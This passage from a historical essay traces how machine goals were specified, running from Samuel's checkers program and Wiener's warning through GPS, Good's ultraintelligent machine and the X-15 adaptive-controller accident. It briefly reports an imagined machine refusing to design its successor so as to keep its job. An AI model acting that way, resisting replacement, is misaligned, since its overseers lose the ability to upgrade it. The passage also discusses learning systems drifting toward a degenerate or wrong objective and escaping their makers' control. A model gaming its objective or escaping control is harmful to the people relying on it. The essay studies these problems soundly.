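Each quantity is the program's figure minus the opponent's, so a positive value favours the program. Piece advantage compares the pieces left on the board, with a king counting as one and a half ordinary pieces. Other features include mobility and control of the centre. The weights p, w₁, w₂ and so on set how much each quantity counts.

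Suppose the program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. After A the positions score +20 and −7, and after B they score +4 and +3. Move A leads to the best position only if the opponent cooperates. The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score, which makes A worth −7 and B worth +3. It therefore plays B. This rule, called *minimax*, also works for longer sequences of moves, by passing scores back from the last positions to the first.

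The program usually looked at least three moves ahead, and never more than twenty. It looked further ahead when a capture was pending, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces means little.

### Learning from the search

Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In *rote learning*, the program stored positions from earlier games with the scores its search had given them. If a later three-move search ended at a stored position, the stored score reflected three further moves, so the program in effect looked six moves ahead. Its memory tape eventually held about 53,000 positions.

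This method could unexpectedly leave the program with no basis for choosing moves that made progress toward a win. Two kings can nearly always beat one, so once the program had stored those positions, every move seemed to lead to a win. Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly each time the search passed it back a move, so that a near win scored higher than a distant one. Several of his early attempts to make the program learn had failed because they lacked this "sense of direction".

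In the second method, which Samuel called *generalization*, the program adjusted the weights. It compared the score the formula had given a position with the score it later found by searching ahead. Searching further ahead should give a better estimate, so the difference between the two scores, which he called *delta*, showed how far off the formula was.

A simple scoring formula might have two terms, piece advantage with weight p = 8 and mobility with weight w = 1. If the pieces are level and the program has a mobility advantage of 3, the formula gives 3. The search then finds that the program can win a piece and keep a mobility advantage of 1, which scores 8 + 1 = 9. Delta is 9 − 3 = 6, so the formula scored the position too low, and mobility needed more weight. With w = 4, the formula gives 12 and the search gives 8 + 4 = 12, so delta is zero. At this weight, a mobility advantage of 3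 serves as a sign that the program is about to win a piece.

Samuel's own rule was less direct. The program recorded how often each term's sign agreed with that of delta and set the weights from those correlations. It used sixteen learned terms at a time from a list of thirty-eight and regularly replaced the weakest. It practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its formula after each move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game and adopted Alpha's if Alpha did better.

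Feedback made Samuel's program unstable, as it had steam engines. At first the program compared a score calculated with old weights against one calculated with new weights, and the weights began to oscillate. Samuel likened this to the instability that long delays cause in an electrical feedback loop. He fixed it by recalculating the saved score after each change to the weights.

In the first test series, Alpha won 16 games against Beta and lost 12. At least twenty different terms held the largest weight at some time. After several changes to the program, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. The two results aren't strictly comparable, partly because a programming error stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's formula during some of the second series. People who played against the program called it "tricky but beatable", and later a better-than-average player. In a sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning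 Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported a much better learning method but said the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

### Why the program could not change the weight on pieces

The learning rule rewards agreement between two scores, which can agree even if neither has anything to do with winning. In the two-term example, the formula and the search agree when 3w = p + w, or p = 2w. The values p = 8 and w = 4 satisfy this, but so do p = 0 and w = 0. If the program could change both weights, it might set them to zero. Every position would then score zero, delta would always be zero, and the program would have no basis for choosing a move.

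Samuel described this problem in a footnote. The program might keep only terms that never vary, such as a count of the squares on the board, which would make its scores perfectly consistent but useless. He prevented this by calculating the piece-advantage term separately and not letting the program alter it. Capturing a piece then always changed the score, and the program had to adjust the other terms to predict such changes.

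The values p = −8 and w = −4 also satisfy the equation, and they describe a program that plays to lose its pieces. Samuel wrote that if he reversed the sign of the piece-advantage term, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and practice would make it better at giving pieces away. The experimenter therefore had to set the sign, which Samuel described as one of the instructions "defining its task".

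This was an early engineering remedy for a goal that might drift. Samuel fixed one term of the formula himself, as Ashby had set the limits on the homeostat's needles, and let the machine revise the rest. The remedy works only if the program has no access to the fixed term and that term is a good substitute for what the designer wants.

Piece advantage was a fairly good substitute for winning in checkers. A player loses by being unable to move, usually because the other side has captured everything. Samuel's program tested for this separately but could rarely search far enough ahead to see the end of a game, so it mostly pursued pieces instead. After 28 games, the generalizing program still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a corner of the board. The piece advantage in that position stays the same until the final capture, so the fixed term for it gives almost no guidance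 on how to reach that capture.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener gave his warning as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), appeared in *Science* the following May. The essay has no equations, but it contains an argument with three premises.

**Learning machines can act in ways their programmers did not foresee.** The simplest game-playing machine gives each feature of a position a fixed weight, so an opponent soon learns how it plays. A machine that also adjusts its weights using past games may stop losing to the same tricks. According to Wiener, checkers machines could clearly beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours and so "escape from the completely effective control" of the people who made them. He accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but he worried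 that they might do so only after it has finished its task.

**The machines act faster than people can correct them.** Wiener described human action as feedback action, which depends on information about what is happening. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand, because they don't receive signals about the position of their limbs. Similarly, a person with a switch that stops a machine may not know to use it until too late. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener wrote that if the boy had needed to look up the spell that stops the broom, he might have drowned before he found it.

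**Machines pursue the purpose they are given, which may differ from the one meant.** Wiener's most serious example was a machine that learns to decide when to launch weapons in a "push-button" war. Its builders could not train it on real wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons would change too quickly for the experience to stay useful. They would have to use a war game with rules for winning. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival.

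The war game shows why a better programmer might not solve the problem. Samuel could train his program on the game he cared about, and its losses did no harm. The builders of the military machine must train it on war games instead, and they couldn't test how well those games match a real war until they fought one.

Wiener concluded from these premises that if we use a machine that we cannot interfere with once it has started, because it acts too quickly and irrevocably, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), a chapter on fitting AI systems to human values, treats this sentence as an early statement of its own subject. It quotes the sentence without the words about speed, which explain why the purpose has to be right from the start. If users can stop and correct a machine in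 time, it may safely begin with a faulty purpose.

The third premise was older than the checkers program. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an unpublished essay that Wiener wrote for the *New York Times* in 1949, in which he predicted that machines would do exactly what people asked, even when people should have asked for something else. By 1960 he could also cite a working machine that learned as an example.

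Wiener also compared machines to slaves, but this comparison is much weaker than the rest of his argument. He wrote that a slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. A slave, however, has aims of his own from before he was enslaved. Samuel's program had no such aims, and the argument about purposes does not require any.

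### What mathematics would have had to add

One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner, who learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The loss grows with the speed of the machine and the owner's delay. If the factory makes a million bottles a month and sells 400,000, it has 3.6 million unsold bottles after six months. If it makes two million a month and sales stay the same, it has 9.6 million.

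Suppose that in the war game one strategy earns 6 points and leaves all of a country's cities standing, while another earns 9 points and leaves none. A machine that maximises points will choose the second. This example shows that a bad scoring rule can lead to disaster, which nobody doubts, but it doesn't show how common such rules are, or how far a rule can depart from the real aim before the result becomes harmful. Answering those questions requires a theory that covers a whole class of machines and goals, and Wiener did not attempt one.

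Wiener gave a more exact account of learning in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book on cybernetics and religion that he finished in August 1963. He describes a system that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones according to some rule. The system learns if it adjusts this rule in a way that tends to improve its performance by a "criterion of merit", which in a game is winning. By this definition, a machine can learn only relative to a criterion that somebody has supplied, and the definition applies equally to checkers and give-away checkers.

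In the book, Wiener names Samuel's program and asks whether a creator can play a significant game against his own creature. He had in mind the contests between God and the Devil in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, which are shams if the creator is all-powerful. Samuel was a more limited creator, and his program beat him at checkers.

### Samuel's refutation

Wiener had opened his article by rejecting the common belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". Samuel defended that belief in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passages that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, he says that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary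 intentions" that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer specified. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

Samuel was mostly right. His program chose its weights by a procedure he had written, and anyone who repeated the same games from the same starting point would get the same weights. He was also right to reject the image of the machine as a rebellious slave.

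But "put in" can mean that the program and its input determine the result, or that the programmer foresaw it. A simple calculation shows the difference. It starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats. Starting from 26, the sequence reaches 1 after 10 steps and never rises above 40, while from 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs to 9,232. The rule determines every step, yet hardly anyone who reads it would guess the second result. Samuel's premise is about what determines a machine's behaviour, and Wiener's is about what people can foresee in time to act.

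Samuel's own paper contains a case where his premises hold and Wiener's conclusion still follows. If a programmer enters the piece-advantage term with the wrong sign, the program gets steadily better at losing. The machine has no will and doesn't malfunction. Every move follows from the program and the input, and every subsidiary aim derives from the programmer's instruction.

Samuel could answer that a programmer would notice the mistake during the first game and correct it. He would be right about checkers, since the player can see the whole board and nobody suffers if the program plays badly. This is why Wiener needed his premise about speed. The dispute then depends on whether people will discover a wrong instruction before it does serious damage. The answer may differ between a board game, a factory and a missile system, and neither man offered evidence about how often people discover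 such mistakes too late.

Samuel's later remarks partly support Wiener on speed. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), he explains that the program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, making an analysis in a few seconds that would take a person years. He expected programs to modify their own rules, and even their way of modifying them, but insisted that a person would first have to show the machine how. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

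Burck also describes a warning similar to Wiener's, which the engineer David Johnson and the psychologist Arthur Kobler published in *Science*. They feared that military computers would react too fast for the officers nominally in charge to exercise judgment. They also pointed out that a computer might plan a road from physical measurements alone, ignoring how ugly it would be. Burck thought their case one-sided because it assumed that people would take the worst possible course, but he conceded that they had a valid point. He added that military experts were already studying the problem of speed.

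Samuel returned to the subject after Wiener's death. In March 1981 he sent comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, to the mathematician P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works. In drafts of the comments, Samuel (1981) praises the paper, which he dates to 1952, as level-headed. He contrasts it with the 1960 article, in which he sees an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and he calls Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He writes that people who follow Wiener do a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings".

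The drafts also quote with approval Wiener's 1952 statement that the danger from machines is "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", rather than an independent will. This is close to the 1960 warning, since a badly chosen scoring rule is such a shortcoming, and a fast machine carries it out before anyone can intervene. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published by U.S. News & World Report, Wiener also placed the fault with people, calling the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

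Samuel's complaint about man's failings is therefore about who deserves the blame, and the two men largely agreed on that. Blaming the programmer doesn't make the harm less likely. Wiener had given no date for the fears that had not come true by 1981, and they concerned machines with far more power than a checkers program. Samuel noted that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he thought computers would remain much simpler than brains, and that new microchips had greatly narrowed that gap.

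### Goals in the General Problem Solver

While Wiener and Samuel argued about purposes, other researchers were writing programs that stored a goal explicitly. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon worked in artificial intelligence, a new field that had taken its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College and was growing apart from cybernetics. Their General Problem Solver (GPS) separated the method of solving problems from the particular problem. The user entered a starting state, a goal state and a list of *operators*. An operator here is a permitted change to the state, such as moving a block, not a person at the controls.

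GPS compared the present state with the goal, found a difference and looked for an operator that would reduce it. If GPS could not yet use that operator, removing the obstacle became a *subgoal*, and the program applied the same method to it. This method, called *means-ends analysis*, resembles the 1943 definition of purpose as correcting a gap between a present state and a goal, but GPS measured the gap between two descriptions in its memory, with no signal from a physical target.

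Suppose blocks A and B stand on a table, with C on A and D on B, and the goal is to have A on B. The only operator moves one block to the table or onto another block, and it works only if nothing lies on the block or on the place where it is going. GPS finds that A is not on B and selects "move A onto B". C and D are in the way, so it deals with them first.

| Step | Difference to remove | Operator used | Result |
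|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C lies on A | Move C to the table | A is free to move |
| 2 | D lies on B | Move D to the table | B has room for A |
| 3 | A is not on B | Move A onto B | The goal state |

The program derived the step of moving D from the goal and the rules, without being told to, just as Samuel said machines derive subsidiary intentions. It could not take into account any preference the user might have for leaving D in place, because the goal refers only to A and B.

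The user sets this goal, and GPS cannot change it. Its loop runs through descriptions in its memory, which cover only the blocks, the table and the permitted moves. Under this method, the only failure is not reaching the goal. Nothing in the descriptions represents the user or the computer's power switch, so GPS cannot form a subgoal about either. However well it solved the puzzle, it could not try to keep its user from stopping it. Nobody could therefore use the puzzle to study when a machine would have a reason to try.

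The psychologist Ulric Neisser described a related limitation. According to Burck, he observed that a computer concentrates on its assigned problem and ignores everything else, while people serve many motives at once, even when they think they are pursuing one. He thought this harmless in technical work with simple criteria for success, but very important if computers were to make business, military or moral decisions. Newell and Simon were far more optimistic about what programs would achieve, and Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They expected a program's behaviour to depend closely on its surroundings and on its progress towards a goal, but they still assumed that someone other than the program would set that goal.

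### Good's docile machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, considered a machine that could also do the designing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (dated 1965 or 1966 in bibliographies), he defined an *ultraintelligent* machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good (1966) concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point.

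*TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, credits Wiener with the problem of the machine's purpose and Good with the further threat that rapid self-improvement could lead to a loss of control. Good discussed that threat very briefly and did not define docility or propose a way to measure it. His condition that the machine be docile is also partly circular, since people would need to trust its advice about control before they had used that advice to control it.

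He also did not work out whether docility would survive repeated redesign. If each new version had a 99% chance of staying as docile as the last, and the chances were independent, docility would have only about a 37% chance of lasting through a hundred redesigns. The true figure might be much higher or lower, because a docile machine might try to build docile successors, and a slightly disobedient one might not. Samuel had kept his program's task fixed by denying it access to one term in a formula, but a machine that designs its own replacement would write the replacement's whole formula, including that term.

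Good mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He treated the refusal as an obstacle to progress. He suggested that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, but he did not ask what else it might do to keep its job.

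## Optimal and adaptive controllers: the X-15 accident and the 1978 counterexample

While Wiener and Good were writing about the purposes of machines, control engineers were changing how they specified a controller's goal. Until the late 1950s, a designer usually gave a controller a target value, such as a speed or a heading, and adjusted the controller until it held that value without oscillating. Three theorists then made it practical to calculate a controller from a cost function.

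### A cost in place of a set value

Richard Bellman, at the RAND Corporation in California, worked backwards from the end of a task. If the designer knows the lowest cost still to come from every state the plant might reach next, the best action now is the one with the smallest sum of immediate cost and cost to come. In Moscow, Lev Pontryagin and his students found conditions that any lowest-cost path must satisfy, even when the control has a hard limit, such as a rocket motor's full thrust. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman, working in Baltimore, showed how to do the calculation for plants that obey linear equations and have a quadratic cost:

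J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt.

Here x lists the plant's departures from the desired state, u lists the control actions, and Q and R are tables of weights. With a single departure and a single action, the cost is the sum of qx² + ru² over time, so q is the weight on error and r is the weight on effort.

Suppose an aircraft's tilt x, left uncorrected, grows at a rate equal to x, and the control adds u to that rate. The control that minimizes the total of qx² + ru² over all future time is u = −kx, with k = 1 + √(1 + q/r). If q is three times r, k is 3. Raising q to fifteen times r increases k to 5, so the aircraft levels out faster but its tail has to move further for the same tilt.

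The designer chooses the weights, q and r. The theory yields the best controller for any positive q and r, but it doesn't determine whether a ratio of three is better than a ratio of fifteen. In practice, designers try some weights, simulate the controller and change the weights until they like the result.

### An adaptive controller for a rocket aircraft

The calculation needs an equation for the plant, and an aircraft's equation changes as it flies. The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A bomber dropped it at about 14 kilometres, and on its highest flights it climbed to the edge of space and glided back. These flights took roughly twelve minutes. At the top there was so little air that the tail surfaces had almost no effect, and small rockets had to turn the aircraft. On the way down, the effect of the same tail movement grew from slight to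 strong within seconds.

The third X-15 carried the MH-96, an *adaptive* controller (one that changes its own settings in flight) from Honeywell in Minneapolis. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), when the pilot moved the stick, a simple electrical model calculated how fast the aircraft should rotate, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller measured the actual rate of rotation and moved the tail in proportion to the difference. Raising the gain, the ratio of tail movement to that difference, made the aircraft follow the model more closely, but too high a gain made the control loop oscillate.

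The highest safe gain depended on the density of the air. Suppose the loop becomes unstable when gain times tail effectiveness exceeds 10. In thin air, with an effectiveness of 20, the gain can be as high as 0.5. If the effectiveness rises to 100 during the descent, the limit falls to 0.1.

The MH-96 did not measure the air. It raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly and then tried to hold it there. A filter picked out oscillations near the frequency at which the loop would first become unstable. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the rule from the published descriptions:

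y = |filtered control signal| − set level.

The gain fell when y was positive and rose when y was negative. The gain changer, which made these adjustments, therefore had its own target, an oscillation of a fixed small size. Its designers used that oscillation as a sign that the loop was close to its limit.

Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the sign could mislead in two directions. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements all contain some oscillation at the filter's frequency, so they lowered the gain even when the loop was far from its limit. A large, slow signal could drive the electronics to the end of their range and hide the small oscillation, and the gain then rose past the limit. The loop became unstable and went into a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation of constant size. This had already happened in flight.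 According to NASA, pilots on two flights briefly lost control in roll because pitch corrections had used up all the tail's available movement.

The engineers still had good reasons to like the MH-96. It damped oscillations earlier in re-entry than the fixed-gain controllers on the other two X-15s, and they could design it without accurate aerodynamic data. But it removed cues that pilots relied on. Extending the landing gear no longer tilted the nose, and the stick felt the same at any airspeed. Thompson, who flew the X-15, and Welsh wrote that an aircraft with such a controller feels "completely solid to the pilot right up to the point" where he loses control.

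### The last flight of X-15-3

Major Michael Adams took off in X-15-3 on 15 November 1967 with a full programme of experiments. One of them, a moving probe in a wingtip pod, had never operated on a high-altitude flight. The clock times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | The probe's motor begins to arc and sends noise through the electrical system |
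| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports warning lights for the flight computer and instruments |
| 1 min 27 s | He switches his main attitude display to a second, rarely used mode |
| 1 min 33 s | A planned rocking of the wings goes too far, and the nose starts to drift right |
| 2 min 19 s | The pitch and roll dampers disengage |
| 2 min 44 s | The aircraft passes its highest point, about 80 km |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams takes direct control of the small rockets with his left hand |
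| 3 min 46 s | The electrical noise stops |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams radios that he is in a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft comes out of the spin, upside down in a steep dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle and drives the tail back and forth at full speed |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, a biography of the pilot, puts the break-up at 10 minutes and 35 seconds after launch. This looks like a misreading of the time of day, which was almost 10:35. According to the biography, the nose was 15 degrees off course at the peak of the flight and at right angles to the flight path half a minute later. Nobody on the ground knew, because the control room had no display of heading. Thirty-six seconds before Adams reported the spin, the flight controller told him he was in "real good shape".

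According to the biography, the official accident board concluded that the cockpit instruments had worked accurately and that Adams let the aircraft drift because he was distracted, misread his display and possibly had vertigo. The board also found that the electrical noise had weakened the control system and added to his workload, and that the MH-96 then caused the break-up.

Later accounts agree about the break-up but disagree about the drift. NASA (2015), in a history of the X-15, says the electrical trouble made the inertial instruments unreliable and may have disoriented Adams. Barshi and colleagues conclude that he had no reliable control while the noise lasted, and they find no evidence of disorientation during the powered climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They put much of the blame on people outside the cockpit, including managers who had not required environmental tests of the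 probe and ground controllers who did not abort the flight although their own data had turned erratic one minute after launch.

The evidence on the instruments is mixed. Altitude and speed readings from the aircraft disagreed with ground radar from the moment the arcing began, which counts against the board's confidence. But Adams's fatal error concerned heading, and those readings do not show that the display gave him the wrong heading. The display could also mislead because one instrument served two modes. Barshi and colleagues think Adams read it as if it were in its normal mode after he had switched it to the other. Barshi, Orr and Statler also took part in NASA's official review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), and wrote *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), which also points to oversights in the design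 of the pilot's controls and displays. The three works therefore count as a single later view of the accident.

The arcing probe started the sequence, and the display and the silence from the ground let it continue, but the controller destroyed an aircraft that Adams might have saved. The noise from the probe had stopped 44 seconds before the limit cycle began, so it was not driving the tail in the final dive. Adams had already survived the spin, although nobody had worked out a recovery technique for it, and he had enough height to roll upright and pull out. But the gain was now too high for the thickening air, and the oscillation kept the gain changer from reducing it. Loads reached 15 g in alternating directions. Barshi and colleagues believe that Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the MH-96 off when he took manual control, as procedure required.

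Dydek and colleagues tested a different explanation by simulating the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted to about 15 degrees, dived and spun, much as X-15-3 had. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the simulated drift came from losing effectiveness on one side of the tail, whereas the noise that Thompson and Welsh describe lowered the gains generally. The simulation also did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin. With a modern adaptive controller that had a proof of stability, the simulated aircraft survived the same fault. Dydek and colleagues infer that such a controller would have made all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safe, but one fault in one simulation is far too little evidence for that.

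A NASA report quoted in a caption on Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* attributes the accident to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". The word "stable" is odd, since the control loop shook the aircraft apart, but "non-robust" describes the problem that control theorists took up in the following years. A controller is *robust* if it still works when the plant differs from the model used to design it.

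### Doyle's counterexample

Optimal controllers seemed robust without any special effort. In the example of the tilting aircraft, k is never less than 2, whatever weights the designer picks, and the aircraft is stable as long as the correction is more than 1 per unit of tilt. The aircraft therefore stays stable even if the tail delivers only half the expected force, and extra force does no harm. Michael Safonov and Michael Athans extended this result in 1977 to plants with many inputs. For any linear plant with a quadratic cost, the system stays stable if the strength of the control action falls by half (6 decibels) or rises without limit, or if its timing instead slips by up to 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle.

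This guarantee covers only errors in the control action, and other errors can still destabilize the system. Holmberg's *Comments on “A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins of Linear Quadratic Regulators”* discusses an example by Zhang and Fu in which an optimal controller has an arbitrarily small margin against changes elsewhere in the plant. Holmberg accepts the example but shows that their remedy fails even on the plant they designed it for.

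The guarantee also requires the controller to measure every part of the plant's state. Usually it can measure only some of it. MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* describe a student experiment with a levitating magnet in which instruments measure two of the three state variables. Kalman had also devised a filter that estimates the full state. It runs a copy of the plant's equations alongside the plant, compares the predicted measurement with the real one, and corrects its estimate by a fraction of the difference. Unlike Wiener's predictor, it needs no long record of measurements, because the latest estimate sums up the past. The designer then feeds the estimate to the optimal controller as if it were a measurement. Engineers call the combination *LQG*, for linear plant, quadratic cost and Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. It has the lowest expected cost of any controller,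 provided the model is right.

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what safety margins the combination guarantees. His entire abstract is "There are none." He did the work for Honeywell, which made the MH-96.

His proof is a plant with two state variables:

rate of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of x₂ = x₂ + mu + w

The controller can measure only x₁, with some noise. The disturbance w pushes both variables at once. The true strength of the control action is m, which the designer believes to be 1. The designer wants to minimize q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², added up over time. The optimal control is −f times the sum of the estimates of x₁ and x₂, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times its prediction error, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and σ is the strength of the disturbance relative to the measurement noise.

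Take q = σ = 60, which makes f and d both equal to 10. If the controller could measure both variables, the roots would satisfy

s² + (10m − 2)s + 1 = 0,

and the loop would be stable for any m above 0.2. The actuator could lose almost four-fifths of its strength, or gain any amount. With the filter in the loop, the equation is of the fourth degree, and its last term is 1 − 100(m − 1). Stability requires that term to be positive, so m must stay below 1.01. An actuator 2% stronger than expected makes the loop unstable, and a disturbance then doubles about every 16 units of time. On the other side, the loop fails when m drops below about 0.93.

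| Weights (q = σ) | Gains (f = d) | Rise in m before instability | Fall in m before instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4% | 8.5% |
| 60 | 10 | 1% | 7% |
| 9,600 | 100 | 0.01% | 1% |

The permitted rise is 1/(fd), so tighter control and faster estimates shrink the margin, which can become arbitrarily small. The controller in every row is still optimal. The cost function accounts for the expected disturbance but not for the possibility that m is not exactly 1, so the optimization gives up margin for a small gain in performance.

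In practice, a disturbance seldom affects two variables equally, so an engineer could fairly call the example contrived. In 1979 Doyle and his Honeywell colleague Gunter Stein showed that, for many plants, a designer can recover most of the lost margin by calculating the filter as if extra noise entered along with the control action. In effect, the designer uses a false model to get a safer controller. Many LQG controllers have adequate margins, but after Doyle's note a designer had to check each one.

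### A gain that drifts

Adaptive controllers seemed a natural remedy for an inaccurate model because they adjust their own settings as they run. By 1980 several groups had replaced the trial-and-error design used for the MH-96 with adaptation rules that had proofs of stability. The proofs assumed that the form of the plant's equation was correct and that only the values of its coefficients were unknown.

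In 1982 Charles Rohrs and colleagues, Stein among them, tried such rules on a plant that broke the assumption slightly. The controller's designer supposes that the plant is a single lag, which tolerates any gain. The real plant also has a pair of roots about fifteen times faster, of the sort that a motor or a bending beam adds to any machine. With feedback gain k, its roots satisfy

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0.

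Under Maxwell's condition for cubic equations, the system is stable only while 31 × 259 exceeds 229 + 458k, or k is below about 17. The adaptive rule contains no corresponding limit.

The rule changes the gain at a rate proportional to the error times the plant's output. Suppose the command is constant but the output contains a small ripple of height h that the controller cannot remove. The error contains the same ripple, so the product of error and output includes the ripple squared, which is never negative and averages h²/2. The gain therefore rises slowly for as long as the ripple lasts. In the simulations of Rohrs and colleagues, such a loop could appear stable for a long time, until the gain crossed the limit and the output grew without bound. A command that oscillated at about 16 radians a second, the frequency at which the extra roots delay the response by half a cycle, also caused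 instability.

Other researchers soon found remedies. A designer can halt the adaptation when the error is no larger than the expected noise, or make the gain decay towards a safe value. Both remedies require some knowledge of the noise or of the safe range, which adaptive control was meant to make unnecessary.

### Stein's lecture and Bode's integral

Stein drew wider consequences in a lecture called "Respect the Unstable", which he gave in 1989 to a conference of control engineers. He used a theorem of Bode's, whose general sense came up with the telephone amplifier. Let S be the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without feedback, at each frequency. For a stable plant, and under mild conditions that nearly all real loops meet,

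∫ ln S dω = 0,

where ω is frequency in radians a second and the integral runs over all frequencies. Where feedback reduces the error, S is below 1 and its logarithm is negative, so an equal positive area must appear at other frequencies. Stein treated this as a conservation law and compared the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but cannot make it vanish.

For example, a loop that cuts errors to a tenth at frequencies from 0 to 2 removes an area of 2 × ln 10 ≈ 4.6. If the designer can spread that area evenly over the frequencies from 2 to 10, errors there grow by 78%. If the hardware responds well only up to 6, the designer must spread the same area over the frequencies from 2 to 6, and errors there more than triple.

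For an unstable plant, the right-hand side becomes π times the sum of the growth rates of its unstable motions, so the controller must amplify some errors even if the designer reduces none. Stein's main case was the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that was unstable by design. Suppose an aircraft's unstable motion grows as e^(6t) and its actuators and sensors work well up to 40 radians a second. The right-hand side is then 6π ≈ 18.8. Spread evenly over that range, this makes every error about 60% larger than it would be if the right-hand side were zero. With a growth rate of 12, the figure is 157%. A different cost function or a cleverer algorithm cannot change this, because the law applies to every linear controller for that plant.

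Stein also pointed out that a controller for an unstable plant must never stop working, and that it can hold the plant only near its resting point because real actuators have limits. Such limits had contributed to the loss of X-15-3, whose tail was already moving as fast as it could during the limit cycle that broke up the aircraft.

### Designing for the worst plant

*Robust control* grew out of these results in the 1980s. The designer states a set of plants that might turn out to be the real one, and looks for the controller whose worst result over that set is best:

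choose the controller that minimises (the largest cost over all plants in the set).

*H-infinity* control, a version of robust control that George Zames introduced in 1981, minimizes the greatest factor by which the loop can amplify a disturbance. The mathematics resembles a game in which an opponent picks the most harmful disturbance, so the controller follows the same minimax rule as Samuel's checkers program.

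Making a controller robust to errors in the model can increase its steady error. For example, the plant with three equal lags from the discussion of hunting becomes unstable at a gain of 8. A designer who trusts the model might choose a gain of 7, which gives a steady error of 12.5%. If the plant is actually 50% stronger than the model, the effective gain is 10.5 and the loop is unstable. A designer who allows for this possibility must keep the gain below 5.3. A gain of 5 keeps the loop stable across this range, but raises the steady error on the expected plant to about 17%. If the plant might be twice as strong as the model, the gain must stay below 4, which puts the steady error on the expected plant above 20%.

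The guarantee covers only the plants in the stated set. A designer in 1967 could have allowed for large changes in the tail's effectiveness, which the MH-96 already handled well, but few would have thought to include a wingtip motor that put noise into the gain changer.

The set also contains only plants. The designer still writes Q and R, the controller cannot alter them, and the worst case is judged by the cost they define. Danger now meant a mismatch between the model and the plant, which engineers could measure, bound and prove theorems about. They had no similar way to measure how far a cost function was from what its users wanted. Kalman asked in 1964 which cost functions a given controller minimises, but he wanted to know which controllers deserve to be called optimal, not to study mistaken goals.

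The MH-96's gain changer adjusted the gain to maintain a small oscillation at one frequency, but electrical noise supplied part of that oscillation while the aircraft lost control authority. Control engineers treated this as an error in the model, which had left out the noise and the limits of the tail, and they responded with better filters and by designing for larger sets of plants. One could instead call it a badly chosen target, like a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing.

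## Adaptive cruise control: risk as a cost and as a limit

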